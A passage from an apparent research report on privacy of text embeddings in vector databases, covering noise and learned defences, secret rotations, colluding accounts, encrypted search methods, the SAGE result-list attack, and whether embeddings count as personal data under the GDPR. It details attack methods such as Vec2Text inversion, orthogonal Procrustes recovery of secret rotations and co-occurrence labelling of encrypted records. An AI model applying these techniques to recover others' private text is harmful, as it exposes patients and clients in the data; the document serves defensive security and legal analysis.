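where mᵢ is the weight of dimension i, scaled so that the weights average 1. With two dimensions and weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the first number gets three times as much noise as the second. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary Laplace mechanism, which spreads noise equally in every direction.

Tsai and colleagues define leakage as the attacker's accuracy in predicting the sensitive words. They used Vec2Text to attack GTR embeddings on FiQA and on STS12, where the task is to judge how similar two sentences are. The table gives percentages, with the protected versions at ε = 10.

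| Protection | STS12 leakage | STS12 task score | FiQA leakage | FiQA search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 33.6 |
| Laplace noise | 22.3 | 60.7 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| SPARSE | 19.3 | 65.3 | 31.6 | 23.5 |

SPARSE does slightly better than equal noise on both counts. On FiQA, the only search task in the table, it lost 30% of search quality and still leaked 41% as much as unprotected vectors. At ε = 20, it kept 97% of search quality and leaked 53% as much.

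This casts doubt on the apparent success of noise at λ = 0.01. Ordinary Laplace noise at ε = 20 reduced search quality on FiQA by 4%, and Vec2Text still predicted 56% of the sensitive words. The two experiments differ in several ways, but it seems an attacker could recover many names even when BLEU collapses.

The results also depend on the attack. On STS12 at ε = 10, SPARSE reduced leakage from 60% to 19% under Vec2Text, but only from 53% to 30% under Song and Raghunathan's older word-predicting attack. The older attack recovered more from protected vectors, probably because it doesn't have to write a coherent sentence. The main results do not separate attackers trained on clean vectors from attackers retrained on protected ones.

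On hospital notes from MIMIC-III, SPARSE lowered leakage of the patient's sex from 88% to 28% and of diseases from 70% to 18%. Random guessing would get the sex right about half the time, so 28% must be the share of cases in which the attack produced the right word. A classifier trained only to predict sex might do much better.

Words that the owner didn't list get less protection. When SPARSE protected one weekday, leakage fell by 76% for that day, 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated words. The formal guarantee is uneven in the same way. It measures the distance between two inputs by dividing the difference in each dimension by the square root of that dimension's weight. SPARSE adds a millionth to each weight to avoid dividing by zero, so a difference of 0.01 in a dimension with zero weight counts as a distance of 10. At ε = 10, that distance allows the odds to change by a factor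 of e¹⁰⁰.

The ε of 10 in these experiments is not comparable with Kurilenko's. Taken literally, the Laplace formula produces noise with an average length of 768 / ε, or about 77 at ε = 10, while the vector itself has length 1. The reported task scores would be impossible with that much noise, so the experiments probably use some other scale.

### Learned perturbations

A defender can also train a network to choose how to alter a vector. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out changes and learns from a reward. The reward falls when the altered vector moves far from the original, when a classifier labels it as containing personal information, and when it lies far from the centre of a cluster of other vectors. The last penalty makes the vector look more typical.

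The network proposes a random change δ and a second network proposes a direction u of length 1. TextCrafter removes the part of δ that points along u and scales the rest to a fixed length r:

v′ = v + r × (δ − (δ · u)u) / ‖δ − (δ · u)u‖

Tang and colleagues prove that the change to a vector always has length r. This limits how much the vector is distorted, but it is not a differential privacy guarantee because it doesn't limit what an attacker can recover.

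Against Vec2Text, TextCrafter held BLEU below 3 and ROUGE-L below 15 out of 100, while classifiers working on the altered vectors kept an accuracy of at least 70% on four datasets. Tang and colleagues report a gain of more than ten percentage points over Gaussian noise with similar privacy. But the classifiers only had to separate a few groups, for example by judging the sentiment of a film review or sorting news by subject, which is much easier than finding one contract among a million. The main comparison used r = 2.5. For 768-number vectors of length 1, random noise of that length corresponds to a λ of about 0.09, close to the level at which GTR's search collapsed. Learned changes may do less harm than random ones, but without a search test there is little reason to use TextCrafter in a vector database.

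EGuard, another learned defence, passes embeddings through a network trained to reduce how much the output reveals about the text (their mutual information). Kurilenko says it partially protects documents but does not credit it with preserving the original search ranking.

Tang and colleagues criticise plain Gaussian noise because adaptive attackers can soon filter it out, yet they report no test of TextCrafter against an attacker who has retrained on its protected vectors. A tenant who can export the protected vectors of their own documents would have the text-vector pairs needed for that retraining, without seeing the network that altered the vectors.

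### Secret rotation and scaling

Rotation changes every number and leaves search exactly as it was. A quarter turn takes (x, y) to (−y, x). The law firm's question (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and its contract (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Their similarity was 0.96 and stays the same:

(−0.6) × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

This holds for any rotation matrix R in any number of dimensions, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

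(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

Rotating all the vectors the same way changes neither their lengths nor their dot products, so every cosine stays the same. Multiplying all vectors by one secret number also preserves cosines, but if the originals had length 1, a thief can undo it by dividing each vector by its length. If the application multiplies each dimension by a different secret factor, it has to divide the query's dimensions by the same factors to keep the dot products unchanged.

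Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated 500 deleted GTR embeddings with a random 768 × 768 matrix. Vec2Text's ROUGE-L fell to 0.073, the same as for meaningless vectors. When they undid the rotation, it rose to 0.215, close to the 0.207 for vectors that had never been rotated. They conclude that the defence fails because an intruder can find the matrix in the server's configuration files. Their test only shows that someone who has the matrix can undo the rotation. The server doesn't need a copy if the client keeps the matrix and rotates each query before sending it.

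Keeping the key secret is still not enough if the attacker knows some of the texts. Suppose the attacker has the ordinary embeddings aᵢ of a few documents and their rotated versions bᵢ. The rotation that fits them best minimises

Σᵢ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖²

and has a direct solution, known as orthogonal Procrustes. Kurilenko tried this on embeddings with 192 numbers, then used the estimated rotation to look for other documents among 10,000.

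| Known pairs | Right document ranked first | Right document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

About 192 pairs, one per dimension, were enough to recover the rotation almost exactly. The attacker can then reverse it and run any inversion model trained on the original encoder, with no retraining. Fewer pairs are enough to recognise a document the attacker has a copy of. When Kurilenko hid 500 target paragraphs among 100,000 others, an attacker with 100 pairs could identify the right one 99.8% of the time.

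In a shared database, a tenant can get the pairs from its own documents. Using one rotation for all tenants therefore gives hardly any protection against a tenant who obtains the others' stored vectors. If each tenant has a separate secret rotation, those pairs are useless against the others. An attacker without any pairs could try vec2vec, since a rotation doesn't change the vectors' positions relative to each other. Kurilenko did not test this kind of attack.

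Kurilenko's own system, also called SHARD, sorts the vectors into cells and gives each cell its own secret rotation. The most informative part of each vector is left unrotated for a first, rough search. With one cell, 32 known pairs were enough to match over 90% of documents. With 256 cells, an attacker whose known documents were scattered at random needed 8,192 pairs. That is about 34 per cell, so an attacker who can plant documents similar to the victim's needs no more than with one cell.

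Kurilenko tested SHARD against an attacker who knew the design. Without the cell's key, the word overlap between Vec2Text's output and the original text fell from 0.67 to 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attacker could do better by ignoring the rotated part and inverting only the open part, which gave an overlap of 0.33 or 0.54, depending on how much SHARD left open. Knowing eight pairs per cell raised the overlap slightly, to 0.34 or 0.56.

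### Colluding accounts

An operator can leave the stored vectors alone and add noise to the similarity scores at each search. This doesn't help against a stolen disk, but it limits what users can learn from their results, such as whether a particular memo is in the collection. The database has to add the noise before it picks the top results, because otherwise the choice reveals the true order.

Services that do this usually set a privacy limit ε for each account. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, shows that such a limit understates what several accounts can learn together. If k accounts search the same index and pool their results, their joint limit is about

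√k × ε

Each account's searches carry independent noise, so k accounts asking the same question can average their answers and shrink the noise by a factor of √k. If each account has ε = 1, ten accounts together reach an ε of about 3.2, and 25 reach about 5. The permitted change in odds rises from a factor of 2.7 for one account to roughly 150 for 25. Burnat's upper bound also has a smaller second term, which would add 1.8 to ε for 25 accounts at a failure probability of one in a million.

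The result applies to accounts that are all allowed to search the same index, such as those of 25 law firm employees probing for a memo that only the partners should know about. Other tenants learn nothing about the firm's index unless access control fails, in which case the same formula applies to their accounts.

To hold 25 colluding accounts to a joint ε of 1, the operator would have to limit each account to an ε of about 0.2, which takes five times as much noise and makes search worse for every honest user. The operator also has to guess how many accounts are colluding. Burnat proposes an audit that certifies a joint limit for groups up to a declared size, but acknowledges that colluders who deliberately vary their queries may evade the method for estimating group size.

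## Does encrypted search protect them?

Encrypted search can hide stored vectors from a thief or an administrator who controls the server, while still letting the server find the vectors nearest to a query. The strongest versions take seconds per query or depend on special processors. The faster ones usually reveal to the server which records each search returns, and an attacker can sometimes work out from this alone what the records are about.

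Unlike encryption at rest, encrypted search also protects the vectors while the database is running. Most of the methods below assume that customers compute embeddings on their own machines, because an operator that runs the encoder receives the plain text.

### Encryption that keeps distances comparable

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) alters vectors with a secret key so that close vectors stay roughly close. The server can then build an ordinary HNSW index on the encrypted vectors. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, simulate DCPE as

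x′ = sx + η

where s is a scaling factor and η is a random vector of length at most sβ/4. Two vectors each move by up to that amount, so after removing the scaling, the distance between them is wrong by at most β/2. The server therefore ranks two records correctly whenever their true distances from the query differ by more than β. A larger β hides more but makes search less accurate.

Quiver, an open-source vector database, offers DCPE. When Zhang and colleagues searched it for the 100 nearest records, it found about 98% of them at β = 0.1 and 69–77% at β = 1.6.

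If the original vectors had length 1, a thief can undo the formula's scaling, leaving only the noise. With 768 numbers per vector, β = 0.1 corresponds to noise of about λ = 0.0009 on the scale of the earlier noise experiments, and β = 1.6 to about 0.014. Those experiments suggest that Vec2Text would still work well at β = 0.1 but poorly at β = 1.6 without retraining. On this estimate, DCPE tuned for accurate search would hardly hinder inversion, though a product may add other secret steps that the estimate leaves out.

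A second step can make up for the lost accuracy. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) uses DCPE to find a shortlist, then reranks it with a slower kind of encryption that lets the server compare distances exactly. The system also handles search conditions such as a price range. The user's machine finds which parts of the index cover the range and tells the server to search only those, so the server never receives the range itself.

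At 95% recall, Wang and colleagues' system answered at least 100 times as many queries per second as the secure alternatives, which they had adapted from existing methods. The system still reveals to the server how the index links the records, how the distances compare and which records each query returns. Wang and colleagues rely on the known security of each component and don't offer a new security proof for the combination.

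### Scoring vectors without decrypting them

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. Suppose the law firm encrypts its question (0.8, 0.6) and the server holds the contract's vector (0.6, 0.8). The server computes

Enc(0.8) × 0.6 + Enc(0.6) × 0.8 = Enc(0.96)

where Enc marks an encrypted number. Only the firm has the key, so only the firm can read the similarity of 0.96. The contract's vector can be encrypted too, at a higher cost.

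Scoring every record this way is too slow for large collections. By its own account, the company Miriel AI needed eight GPUs to search ten million encrypted face vectors. At that rate, a collection of 1.39 billion would take about 1,100 GPUs. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, one of whom works at Miriel AI, searched a collection of that size on one GPU by scoring only a small part of it:

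1. The server scores the encrypted query against the centres of about 1,000 large groups of images and returns the encrypted scores.
2. The client decrypts them and names the best 16 groups.
3. The server scores the roughly 18,000 smaller groups inside those, and the client picks the best 64.
4. The server scores the images in those 64 groups, and the client decrypts the scores and keeps the top ten.

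The system searches at most about 110,000 of the 1.39 billion vectors per query. To save more time, it shortens the vectors from 512 numbers to 256. The right image was among the top ten for 90% of queries, and a query took about six seconds. A lighter setting took 1.8 seconds and found the right image 78% of the time. These times exclude network time and the client's decryption.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. An encrypted vector takes up about 102 KB at the six-second setting, so the whole collection would need 142 TB, compared with under 3 TB for the original vectors at 32 bits per number. The 142 TB is a calculated figure, because the prototype kept the collection in plaintext on the server and encrypted the vectors each query needed. The six-second time assumes that those encrypted vectors are already on disk. When they were encrypted during the query, it took about 3.5 times as long.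 The experiment therefore shows that one GPU can do the arithmetic, but it did not test a fully encrypted database of this size.

The server sees which groups the client requests, but never the query, the scores or the final choice. If the client often requests two groups for the same query, they probably hold similar images. From 10,000 queries, Isozaki and colleagues could identify 72% of each large group's ten nearest neighbours.

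The client can hide its choices by requesting extra groups as decoys, but choosing new decoys each time fails when someone repeats a query. If a query needs groups 3 and 8, the client might request {3, 8, 11, 20} the first time and {3, 8, 5, 17} the second. Only 3 and 8 are in both requests. Giving each group a fixed set of decoys avoids this, because the client then sends the same request whenever the query is repeated. With fixed decoys, the share of neighbours that the researchers could identify fell from 72% to 2%, but each query took about 15 seconds.

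### Two cheaper compromises

Kurilenko's SHARD encrypts the query but not the documents, whose vectors it protects only with secret rotations. The client does the first, rough search itself. It then rotates the query to match each cell that contains a candidate and encrypts the rotated queries. The server multiplies them by the stored vectors and returns encrypted scores that only the client can decrypt.

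Reranking 128 candidates took a median of 2.4 to 2.7 seconds on a desktop processor, depending on the encoder. Packing several rotated queries together cut the upload from about 10 MB to between 1.3 and 2.7 MB but raised the median time to about 3.0 seconds. The server's reply was 30 MB either way, and downloading it would take another 2.4 seconds over a 100-megabit connection.

The server sees the candidates' identifiers and can compare documents in the same cell, since they share a rotation. Old copies remain useful even if the keys are changed after a breach, because the unrotated part of each vector and the length of the rotated part stay the same. Someone with copies from before and after the change could use either of these to match at least 99.96% of the records present in both.

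*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use encryption. For each document, a language model writes ten queries that the document could answer. The database stores the embeddings of those queries, in shuffled order, instead of the document's own embedding. A lease might become "When does Orrin Dale's lease end?" and nine other queries. When a search matches one of them, the application looks up the document it belongs to.

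Recovery was scored with ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the reconstruction and the original document. Vec2Text averaged 0.91 on unprotected vectors, about 0.40 with noise at λ = 0.01, and 0.27 with Shadow Queries. An attacker who knew the method gathered the ten vectors that seemed to belong together, reconstructed each query, and had a language model piece the document together, which raised the Shadow Queries average to 0.34. All the documents were cut to 32 tokens.

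These scores probably understate the leak, because they measure how closely the output matches the document, and a stored query can itself contain the secret. Anyone who recovers the question about Orrin Dale's lease learns that he has a lease. Vec2Text also reconstructs short questions best. Across the ten test collections, 48% to 80% of a document's words appeared in at least one of its ten queries.

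The method also needs ten vectors per document. With it, search quality (NDCG@10) rose from 0.243 to 0.281 on scientific claims but fell from 0.412 to 0.337 on a collection of arguments. The method still reveals to the server which records each search matches.

### Secure hardware and hidden disk reads

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The database decrypts vectors only inside this area, so the server's administrator sees only encrypted data. It can still compare the vectors at nearly normal speed. Google Cloud and other providers rent out machines with this feature.

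Protected memory is expensive for a large index, however. *ONYX* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 64 GB index of 20 million vectors. At the Google Cloud prices it quotes, that much memory costs about $77 a month. An SSD is far cheaper, but it is outside the protected area, so the administrator can watch which blocks the program reads, even though the blocks are encrypted.

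Oblivious RAM hides which block a program reads. It arranges the disk as a tree and assigns each block to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a block, the program fetches data from every node on its path, then assigns the block to a new random path, so two reads of the same block look unrelated.

This multiplies the amount of data the program has to read, so Onyx reduces how much data the search requests. It uses small, compressed versions of the vectors to rule out most candidates and fetches full vectors only for the few that remain. It also uses a shallower tree, which reduces the number of reads per block.

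Onyx answered about 70 queries per second on the 20 million vectors, at 12 milliseconds each and 90% recall, using one virtual processor, 4 GB of memory and one SSD. That machine would cost about $24 a month. Rathee and colleagues compare Onyx with Compass, which uses oblivious RAM without secure hardware. Compass takes over a second per query on ten million vectors and answers about 100 queries per dollar, compared with more than eight million for Onyx.

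Onyx's security proof covers only disk reads. It assumes that the processor works as designed and that the program inside has no bugs. It excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory use. Physical attacks are a real concern. Onyx cites two 2026 papers on breaking this kind of protection with a device inserted between the processor and its memory.

Onyx returns only the identifiers of the matching vectors. If the application then fetches the passages from ordinary storage on the same server, the administrator sees which ones it opens.

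### What the list of results reveals

SAGE, an attack that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses only the identifiers of the records each search returns. The attacker cannot read the vectors, queries or scores. But similar records tend to appear in the same results, so each search provides some evidence of which records are similar.

Suppose a server holds seven encrypted medical records and sees five searches return these sets:

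{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, {4, 5, 6}

SAGE links each pair of records with a weight equal to the number of searches that returned both divided by the number that returned at least one.

- Two searches returned both records 1 and 2, and three returned at least one, so the weight is 2/3.
- Records 5 and 6 always appeared together, in two searches, so the weight is 1.
- One search returned both 4 and 5, and four returned at least one, so the weight is 1/4.

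The strong links form two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, with only weak links between them. Replacing each identifier with a fixed code name would not change the weights.

The attacker still has to find out what the groups are about. If they know that record 2 concerns cardiology and record 6 dermatology, they can give the same labels to the records linked to each, and then label the searches too. The last search returned one record from the cardiology group and two from the dermatology group, so it was probably about dermatology.

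In the main tests, the researchers watched 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records, and gave the attacker the correct labels for 1% of the records. The table shows the percentage of the other returned records that SAGE labelled correctly. The last column is for Quiver's DCPE at β = 1.6.

| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the most common | SAGE, unencrypted search | SAGE, DCPE search |
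|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 45.1 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Yahoo Answers (questions) | 10 | 31.8 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 5.3 | 27.8 | 27.1 |

DCPE barely affected the attack, although at this setting it caused searches to miss about a quarter to a third of the true nearest records. The wrong results were evidently similar enough to the right ones to keep the groups intact.

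SAGE recovers a record's category, not its text, so it might show that a record is about cardiology but not whose it is or what it contains. A version given only the frequency of each category, with no labelled records, reached 66.9% on the news articles but did worse than the simple guess on the medical questions and the photographs. Lists of 100 results also help the attacker. SAGE was generally less accurate with very short lists, and many RAG applications request far fewer than 100 results.

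In a shared database, a correct tenant filter limits the attack further. If no search returns records from two tenants, no links connect their records, so an attacker who knows the labels of tenant A's records learns nothing about tenant B's. To extend the attack to B, they would need labels for some of B's own records.

An operator could break the links over time by regularly changing the identifiers. In a simulation of this, SAGE became much less accurate when the attacker could recognise the labelled records only before the first change. But that result depends on the untested assumption that nothing else would connect the old and new identifiers. Hiding which records a search touches, as Onyx does for disk reads, addresses the cause of the links.

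### Which attackers each method stops

The table assumes that only the customer holds the keys or, for secure hardware, that they never leave the protected area.

| Method | What a thief with a disk or backup gets | What an administrator also sees during searches |
|---|---|---|
| DCPE | Scaled and noisy vectors | Which records each search returns |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing readable | Which groups of records each search opens |
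| Secure hardware with oblivious RAM | Nothing readable | When searches happen, but not which records they read |
| SHARD | Vectors that are partly open and partly rotated | Which candidates each search compares |
| Shadow Queries | Ordinary embeddings of the generated queries | The query's embedding and the records it matches |

Homomorphic encryption would have made the stored vectors useless to the intruders in Qdrant's control plane unless they had the customers' keys. Customers would have had to encrypt any stored passages as well.

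Separate encryption keys help protect against a tenant who sends queries through a legitimate account, provided each tenant keeps its own key. If the tenant filter breaks, tenant A then receives only encrypted records from tenant B. Secure hardware does not give this protection if one program decrypts every tenant's data and omits the filter.

None of these methods stops someone who steals a customer's key. In the design by Wang and colleagues, the data owner gives the secret keys to every authorised user, and the security analysis assumes they are all honest. A single stolen laptop could therefore expose the whole collection.

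Encryption also cannot correct a permission that is too broad. If a law firm lets a trainee's assistant search the partners' files, the trainee will still receive a draft merger agreement from those files, even if the server processes the query without reading it.

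## Are embeddings personal data in law?

In the EU, embeddings of text about people are personal data for a company that also holds the text. According to draft guidance from EU regulators, they are also personal data for a host that stores them on the company's behalf. The law is unsettled for someone who has only the vectors, but the answer probably depends on how short the texts were and whether that person can use the encoder.

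The classification matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. Someone who holds anonymous vectors needs no legal basis for keeping them, and doesn't have to erase them on request or report their theft.

### Two questions in the GDPR

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, has issued draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. Under the draft, the first question is whether the information relates to a person, and the second is whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous.

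Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. According to the EDPB, it may do so even if it takes further processing to reveal the link. If a hospital embeds the invented sentence about Maria Keller's admission with ovarian cancer, the resulting 768 numbers may therefore relate to her, even though they don't look like information about her. The embedding of a blank lease form relates to nobody. If a company stores both kinds of embedding together and doesn't handle them separately, it has to treat the whole dataset as containing personal data.

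Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. A reconstruction that lost Keller's name could still identify her if it kept her village and a rare diagnosis.

The law considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. A method doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice because the method is illegal, cannot work, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB wants data holders to consider foreseeable technology as well as today's, and cautions them against relying on a potential attacker's lack of motivation. Someone who can't run an attack may be able to hire a person who can. A contract that forbids inversion helps, but doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

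Cost is a weak defence for short texts, because an attacker can train an inversion model in days on a few GPUs. In the EDPB's view, time and cost would not generally stop anyone from using today's known re-identification techniques, and AI agents will probably reduce both further.

### The same data in different hands

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list linking the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told these people about Deloitte.

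The court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. That depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the authors.

The court assessed the duty to inform, however, from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. They were personal data for the SRB at that time, so it had to tell the commenters who would receive them, whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters. A hospital that plans to send vectors to an outside company would seem to have the same duty towards its patients, even if the vectors would be anonymous to the recipient.

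The EDPB reads the judgment to mean that data is personal for both the holder and the recipient if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it on and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify the people it relates to. On that reading, a company that intends to publish vectors can't call them anonymous just because it can't invert them itself.

### Testing vectors for anonymity

The EDPB's draft proposes three criteria for anonymity: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three can safely count as anonymous. If it fails one, it needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. The draft's discussion of inference covers AI models and salary tables but not embeddings, so applying the criteria to vectors takes some interpretation.

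No Record Isolation requires that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single person. Different texts almost never share a vector, so a set with one note per patient would fail. Failing is only weak evidence that the patients can be identified, because a unique vector doesn't reveal whose it is. The EDPB also warns that re-identification works best on individual records with high dimensionality, by which it means a large amount of information about each person. This is different from the number of dimensions in a vector, since a vector of 1,536 numbers may encode only the word "hello".

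No Linkage requires that the data cannot be matched with other information on the same person. Anyone who has the encoder and a copy of a note can embed the note and look for its vector. Faces and brain scans are easier to match, since a different picture of the same person is often enough. Adding noise may not prevent linkage. The EDPB cautions that it is hard to tell when inaccuracies are large enough to do so, and Kurilenko could still match nearly all vectors after adding enough noise to ruin search.

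Embedding inversion falls under the No Inference criterion. Data fails this criterion if someone can use it to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and depend on the data rather than on general knowledge.

The draft includes a test for that dependence. Let D be the hospital's notes, D′ the same notes without Keller's, and A(D) and A(D′) the vectors that the encoder computes from each. If an attacker can infer Keller's diagnosis from A(D) but not from A(D′), the conclusion depends on her data. If the attack works equally well on both, it relies on patterns in the wider population, and the criterion is not violated.

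Chakraborttii and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave their attack random vectors, and it produced none of the patients' surnames. No such comparison exists for the health questions that Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed.

To violate No Inference, an attacker also has to know when a conclusion is right. In one of the draft's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which, so there is no violation. Attackers often can't tell which parts of a long reconstructed passage are right either, because it reads well even when the names and figures are wrong.

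Short texts offer less protection, because an attacker who has the encoder can confirm an exact reconstruction by comparing its embedding with the stolen vector. Even an inexact reconstruction can identify someone, since Vec2Text recovered most of the full names in short clinical notes.

### Guidance on vector databases and on AI models

Germany's data protection authorities have dealt with vector databases more directly. Their joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, issued the *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* in 2025. This guidance covers a RAG system whose documents contain personal data. In its main scenario, the database stores each vector with its passage. A company needs a legal basis for such a system because the encoder processes personal data from the documents and the database then stores it.

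The company also has to check whether embedding a document still serves the purpose it was collected for, because embedding makes the text searchable in a new way. For example, an employer that collected sick notes for payroll might need a new justification for letting an assistant search them. The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends separating tenants and limiting access by role. If the company meets the law's other requirements, even health data and criminal records may go into the database, where they are easier to control than inside a language model.

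The Datenschutzkonferenz's guidance gives people rights over the vector database to the extent that the database processes personal data, but leaves open whether a vector without its passage is personal data. The guidance lists membership inference and data poisoning (planting false or harmful material) as attacks to guard against, but not embedding inversion. It also assumes that one company runs the whole system, and notes only that splitting the system between operators can raise further issues.

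The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, looks like a closer precedent. In it, the EDPB concluded that a trained AI model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant. This supports the view that unreadable numbers can be personal data if someone can get readable data out of them.

The opinion doesn't carry over directly to vector databases, because training a model mixes information from a huge number of texts into the same parameters. A vector database stores a separate vector for each passage, usually with an identifier, so an operator can find and delete the vector for a particular note, and an attacker can target it. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB treats AI models as a form of aggregated data and considers individual records generally easier to re-identify. The opinion applies more naturally to the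 encoder, particularly if an operator has trained it further on customers' documents.

None of these documents decides whether a text embedding stored without its text is personal data. *EDPS v SRB* was about readable comments, the German guidance mainly deals with cases where the passages are present, and Opinion 28/2024 is about trained models.

### Three holders of the same vectors

Suppose the hospital embeds one-sentence notes about its patients and keeps the notes. A database company hosts the vectors, and a research company later receives a copy of them. The metadata contain no names.

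The vectors are personal data for the hospital because it can look up the note behind each one, however much text an inversion attack can recover. Even if the hospital deleted the notes, it would still have the encoder and a list of its patients, so it could embed likely sentences about each patient and look for a match.

The host normally acts on the hospital's instructions. Under the GDPR, this makes the host a processor and the hospital the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. According to the EDPB, a processor has to judge whether data is personal from the controller's perspective. The vectors are therefore personal data for the host too, even if it cannot invert them. Encrypting them with a key that only the hospital holds would make them safer, but the GDPR would still apply to the host.

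Under *EDPS v SRB*, the answer arguably depends on who holds the data, so a host that has only encrypted numbers and cannot identify anyone would not hold personal data. The EDPB argues that controllers could then avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. This argument is strong, but it rests on the purpose of the law, and the EDPB's draft cites no judgment about hosts to support it, so a court could still disagree.

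If the host uses the vectors for its own purposes, such as improving its search software, whether they are personal data depends on what the host itself can recover from them. A host that also runs the encoder can train an inversion model on public text, or download one if a suitable model exists. I would expect a regulator to call the vectors of one-sentence notes personal data. If the vectors encode page-length passages, the host could point out that published attacks recover the topic but little reliable detail.

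The research company is the hardest case. It works independently, so whether the embeddings are personal data is judged from its own perspective, and it has neither the notes nor the name of the encoder. It could argue that vec2vec often fails to train and recovers mostly topics even when it works. It also couldn't check a reconstruction against the original encoder, so it wouldn't know which guesses were right.

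However, the research company could use the length of the vectors to narrow down the encoder and test the likely ones, or it could hire a specialist. Under the draft, success against a single person can be enough if the attacker can be confident in the result. Vec2vec dates only from 2025, and the EDPB recommends safety margins because data that was once anonymous becomes personal again when identification gets easier.

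The case for treating vectors as personal data is stronger when they encode short notes about named patients, even if the research company holds them. A claim of anonymity is more plausible when the vectors encode long passages and the encoder is unknown, but the company would need to support it with tests on similar text.

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it takes into account the perspective of whoever holds the data. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of changes to EU digital law. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*, the Commission's stated aims are to reduce administration and increase legal certainty for businesses.

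Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a holder without realistic means of identifying the person. If that holder passed it to someone who had such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, such a transfer can instead make the data personal for both parties. If the research company sold its vectors to a firm with the right encoder, the seller would be outside the GDPR under the Commission's version but not under the June draft.

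The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the Commission's version in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". According to *Ranking*, by the campaign group noyb, the original plan would have narrowed the GDPR so much that it no longer covered even online advertising.

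Others regret the loss of the new definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that a May compromise removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, and that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything". Member states were divided in their March comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Austria welcomed keeping the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue work on an updated one.

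Germany and seven other countries asked for more time in June, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the trade association AAVIT. The member states reached a common position in October, which the Council of the EU announced on the 21st in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that this position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or taking similar measures. Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. The existing definition still applies for now.

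### Duties that come with personal data

The GDPR forbids the use of health data and other special categories, such as data on religion or sexual orientation, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Vectors of medical notes would be hard to exclude from these categories, because attackers recover a text's subject more reliably than its other details. The EDPB notes that a dataset with both special-category and other personal data counts as special-category data if the holder can't process the parts separately. A hospital that mixes patients' notes with staff rotas in one index may therefore have to protect all of it as health data.

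Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the hospital needs a contract that binds the host to the hospital's instructions and requires the host to secure the data, help answer people's requests about their data, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The contract should cover vectors, caches and backups as well as text, because a host that regards vectors as anonymous technical data might otherwise keep them. The EDPB says controllers should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

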